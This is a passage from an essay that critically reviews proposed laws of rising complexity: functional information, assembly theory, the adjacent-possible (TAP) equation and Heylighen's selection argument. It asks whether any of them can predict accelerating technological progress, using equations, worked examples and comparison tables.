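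Wong and colleagues present no data, and they admit that nobody can currently calculate functional information for most complex systems, because that requires knowing how well every possible configuration would work. They suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where acetylene might form graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well. The hydrogen could then help to rebuild methane, which keeps Titan's chemistry going. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for the graphene, but ordinary chemistry might also explain its presence, and finding it would not be evidence about organisms or machines.

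Later papers have adopted the law more than tested it. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* lists it among the principles of biology and takes it to mean that life progresses towards greater integration and information processing, a claim that doesn't follow from the formula. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* is more careful and warns that the word "function" may mislead. A tumour that survives treatment is good at persisting, so more functional information can be bad for the patient.

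### Assembly theory

Assembly theory concerns how hard finished objects were to make. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023) defines an object's assembly index as the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts, where anything already built can be reused.

The word COCOA has an assembly index of 3. Joining C and O gives CO, joining CO to another CO gives COCO, and adding A finishes the word. No shorter route exists, because two joins can produce at most four letters. Without reusing CO, the word would take four joins.

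The second quantity is copy number, the number of identical copies found. One complicated molecule might form by accident, but thousands of identical ones suggest a process that makes them repeatedly. The assembly of a whole sample combines both quantities:

$$A = \sum_{i} e^{a_i}\left(\frac{n_i - 1}{N_T}\right)$$

Here *aᵢ* is the assembly index of each kind of object, *nᵢ* is its copy number and *N*_T is the total number of objects. In a sample of 1,000 words, 101 copies of COCOA would contribute *e*³ × 100/1,000, or about 2, while 101 copies of a word with an index of 15 would contribute about 327,000. A word that occurs only once contributes nothing.

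Assembly theory predicts that objects with both a high assembly index and a high copy number never occur without evolution. Scientists can test this universal claim on new samples, including some from other planets. The theory has better evidence than any of the other proposals. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* that experiments so far have found molecules with an index above 15 only in samples from living things.

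But it covers only chemistry. Kempes and colleagues mention technology as a future application. Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, extend the mathematics beyond molecules and offer faster ways to estimate the index, but the experimental support they cite is still for molecules. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) explains that even minerals are difficult because random defects occur at many scales in a crystal, so it is unclear what should count as a copy.

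The best-known objection is that the index adds little to existing measures of complexity. Compression programs such as LZW store a repeated passage once and refer back to it, much as the route to COCOA reuses CO. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity* (2024) argues that the index is a method of this kind and doesn't explain selection or evolution. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) adds that LZW and even simple statistics match or outperform assembly theory at the tasks it was meant for.

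Kempes and colleagues reply with examples in which two objects have the same index but compress differently, or compress equally but have different indices. They also prove that finding the exact index belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method, whereas LZW runs quickly. Their best point is that a short program can calculate the first 100 digits of the number *e*, but a chain molecule that spelled out those digits would still have to form piece by piece, because no computers existed before life to run the program.

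This shows that the index and the compression measures are different quantities, but not that the index is better at detecting life. Kempes and colleagues expect the index to make fewer mistakes because it reflects how molecules form, but the critics' claim was about results on real data, and only a comparison on new samples can settle that.

The dispute matters less to Moravec and Kurzweil's argument than what the theory leaves out. Sharma and colleagues write that they don't model the functional differences that selection might act on. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) points out that a high value of *A* can be evidence of past selection without identifying what stored or copied the successful variants. Jaeger (2024) writes in *Assembly Theory* that the method has merit but doesn't explain evolution in a new way. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) derives the exponential form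 of a newer version of the equation by assuming that selection is at work, so the equation can't also be evidence that it is.

Finding many identical phones on Mars would be excellent evidence that something had evolved, there or elsewhere, but no one could tell from the phones' assembly index whether the next model would be better.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Once people had gliders and internal combustion engines, for example, the aeroplane was one step away. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study this formula for the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP):

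$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \sum_{i=2}^{M_t}\alpha_i\binom{M_t}{i} - \mu M_t$$

*Mₜ* is the number of kinds of thing at step *t*, and μ is the share that disappears at each step. The bracket is the number of ways to choose *i* things from those available, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that succeed.

If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two things become three, then seven, then 127, and then about 10³⁸. If only 1% of combinations succeed, the number takes about 50 steps to grow from two to three and about 15 more to reach four. (The formula allows fractions of a thing.) By step 85 the number has passed ten billion.

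The curve is flat at first because a few things can combine in only a few ways, and most combinations fail. But each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, so the wait for the next one at least halves. Bellina and colleagues used a version of this equation to produce their hyperbola for milestones.

When the sudden rise comes depends on the numbers one puts in. Cortês and colleagues calculated these cases, using the same success rate for combinations of every size:

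| Things at the start | Share of combinations that succeed | Share lost per step | Steps until the number passes ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0 | 7,800 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 94 |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | Never |
| 10 | 1% | 0 | 4 |

Cortês and colleagues describe TAP as a family of equations that users can partly adjust to fit their subject. In one variant, single things can also give rise to new ones, as when an inventor improves a toy without combining it with anything else. The total then grows by a steady 1% a step for about 200 steps before it explodes. At step 150 the curve would look like an ordinary exponential, with no sign of the coming explosion. They conclude that the timing of such an explosion is essentially impossible to predict until it is under way.

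Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, add chance to the model and prove that the number of things must eventually either explode or fall to zero. With ten things at the start, no losses and one particular set of success rates, the explosion comes after about 242 steps on average, and usually within about a dozen steps of that. The model can therefore predict the timing of an explosion quite well if the success rates are already known.

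Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, apply the idea to the world economy from AD 1 to 2015. They argue that people have always tinkered with and combined what they had, and that this was sure to produce a sudden take-off like the Industrial Revolution sooner or later, without any special cause such as English institutions. If they are right, a long stagnation followed by rapid growth is not in itself evidence that the underlying process changed.

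Koppl and colleagues' claim that a take-off is certain is much weaker. Their equation assumes that the number of kinds of goods can only rise, which guarantees a take-off. In the model by Steel and colleagues, losses could prevent one. Koppl and colleagues' model also needs nine parameters, and it takes world population from historical estimates, which already contain a sharp modern rise. In the versions they plot, the world of AD 1 has only 50 or 88 kinds of goods. Steel and colleagues suggest that people had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 3,000 years earlier, and Kauffman co-wrote both papers.

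*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) makes the boldest claim for the equation, that TAP roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules, living species and human tools. But the fits use different versions of the equation. Bellina and colleagues count combinations of every size for milestones and only pairs for population. For economic output, they multiply output by population. When earlier researchers applied TAP to patents, they had to let inventions age to stop the model from exploding.

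There is a good reason to use different versions for life and technology. Cortês and colleagues note that dogs evolve through mutation and by breeding with other dogs, not by merging their genome with that of a coffee bean. Engineers can combine a camera with a telephone, so recombination probably matters much more in technology than among animals. The same equation could therefore cover both, but with numbers so different that the history of animals would not help predict when inventions appear.

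Sharma and colleagues object that the theory leaves out selection and has little power to predict which innovations will happen. A defender could fairly answer that αᵢ already allows for selection, because it counts only the combinations that succeed. But αᵢ then depends on everything a forecaster most needs to know, such as whether the new thing works and whether anyone wants it. A physicist also has to measure a spring's stiffness before predicting how far it will stretch, but that one measurement predicts its response to other weights. Koppl and colleagues instead chose their numbers to fit the whole history they were explaining.

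### Progress from selection alone

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that progress follows from selection itself. Selection removes some of the possible variants and so reduces uncertainty. In the engineer Claude Shannon's sense, information is a reduction in uncertainty, so selection creates information by definition. Heylighen concludes that everything that undergoes variation and selection tends to fit its environment better. He allows for errors and setbacks but thinks evolution is clearly progressive in the long run.

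Heylighen expects this progress in technology to take the form of doing more with less. A competitor who gets more from the same resources has an advantage, whatever people are competing over. He estimates that couriers on horseback carried letters at about 0.03 bits per second, while the fibre-optic cables of his own time carried billions.

The argument from information does not show that less uncertainty means a better fit, because genetic drift also removes variants. When chance alone leaves a population with one of two equally good variants, uncertainty falls by as much as it would under selection, but the population fits its environment no better than before. Fit improves only if the surviving variants were the fitter ones and the environment stayed much the same afterwards.

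Heylighen has also limited what he means by progress. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes him as saying that the preferred direction isn't a preordained course. A system that survives situations A, B and C can't be ranked against one that survives C, D and E, though a system that survives all five ranks above both. This definition is sensible but leaves most comparisons open. For example, a robot can work without air, but a person can live without a chip factory, so neither ranks above the other.

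Heylighen bases his forecast on a different argument, the feedback between population and technology that Korotayev used to explain hyperbolic growth. He suggests that since population stopped growing hyperbolically, "human potential" may be growing that way instead. By this he means health, education and the ability to innovate, which he admits are hard to measure together. He reports estimates of a singularity around 2040, give or take a decade or two, but says he doesn't want to put much emphasis on the number.

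The physicist Eric Chaisson proposed a quantity that is much easier to measure, the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram of a system. *The Beginning and the End* credits him with showing that it has risen across physical, biological and technological systems. A person gives off over a watt per kilogram, thousands of times more than the sun. But it is an odd measure of progress, since an electric kettle uses far more power per kilogram than a laptop. By Chaisson's measure, an LED lamp could be a step back from the old bulb it replaced because it uses a fraction of the power, but Heylighen would count it as progress because it does more with less.

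### Rate, direction or redescription

| Proposal | Evidence from living things | Evidence from technology | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional information | A related measure rises in digital organisms | None so far | A direction, if selection outweighs losses |
| Assembly theory | Separates living from non-living samples of molecules | None so far | A test for past selection |
| Adjacent possible | Rough fits to species and milestones | Rough fits to tools and economic output | A shape, with dates only after fitting |
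| Heylighen's argument | Examples | Examples | A direction, partly by definition |

None of the four proposed laws lets anyone calculate a rate in advance. Two give a direction, but only towards whatever selection favours, which could as easily be a cheaper or more obedient machine as a more intelligent one. The adjacent-possible equation comes closest to a mechanism for acceleration, and it would be much more convincing if someone estimated its success rates from one set of inventions and then used them to predict the growth of another.

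Wong and colleagues compare their search with the discovery that a falling apple and the orbiting moon obey the same law of gravity. Newton connected the two cases by using the speed at which things fall on earth and the moon's distance to calculate how strongly the earth pulls on the moon. No one has yet done a comparable calculation that starts with a measurement of living things and produces a number for machines.
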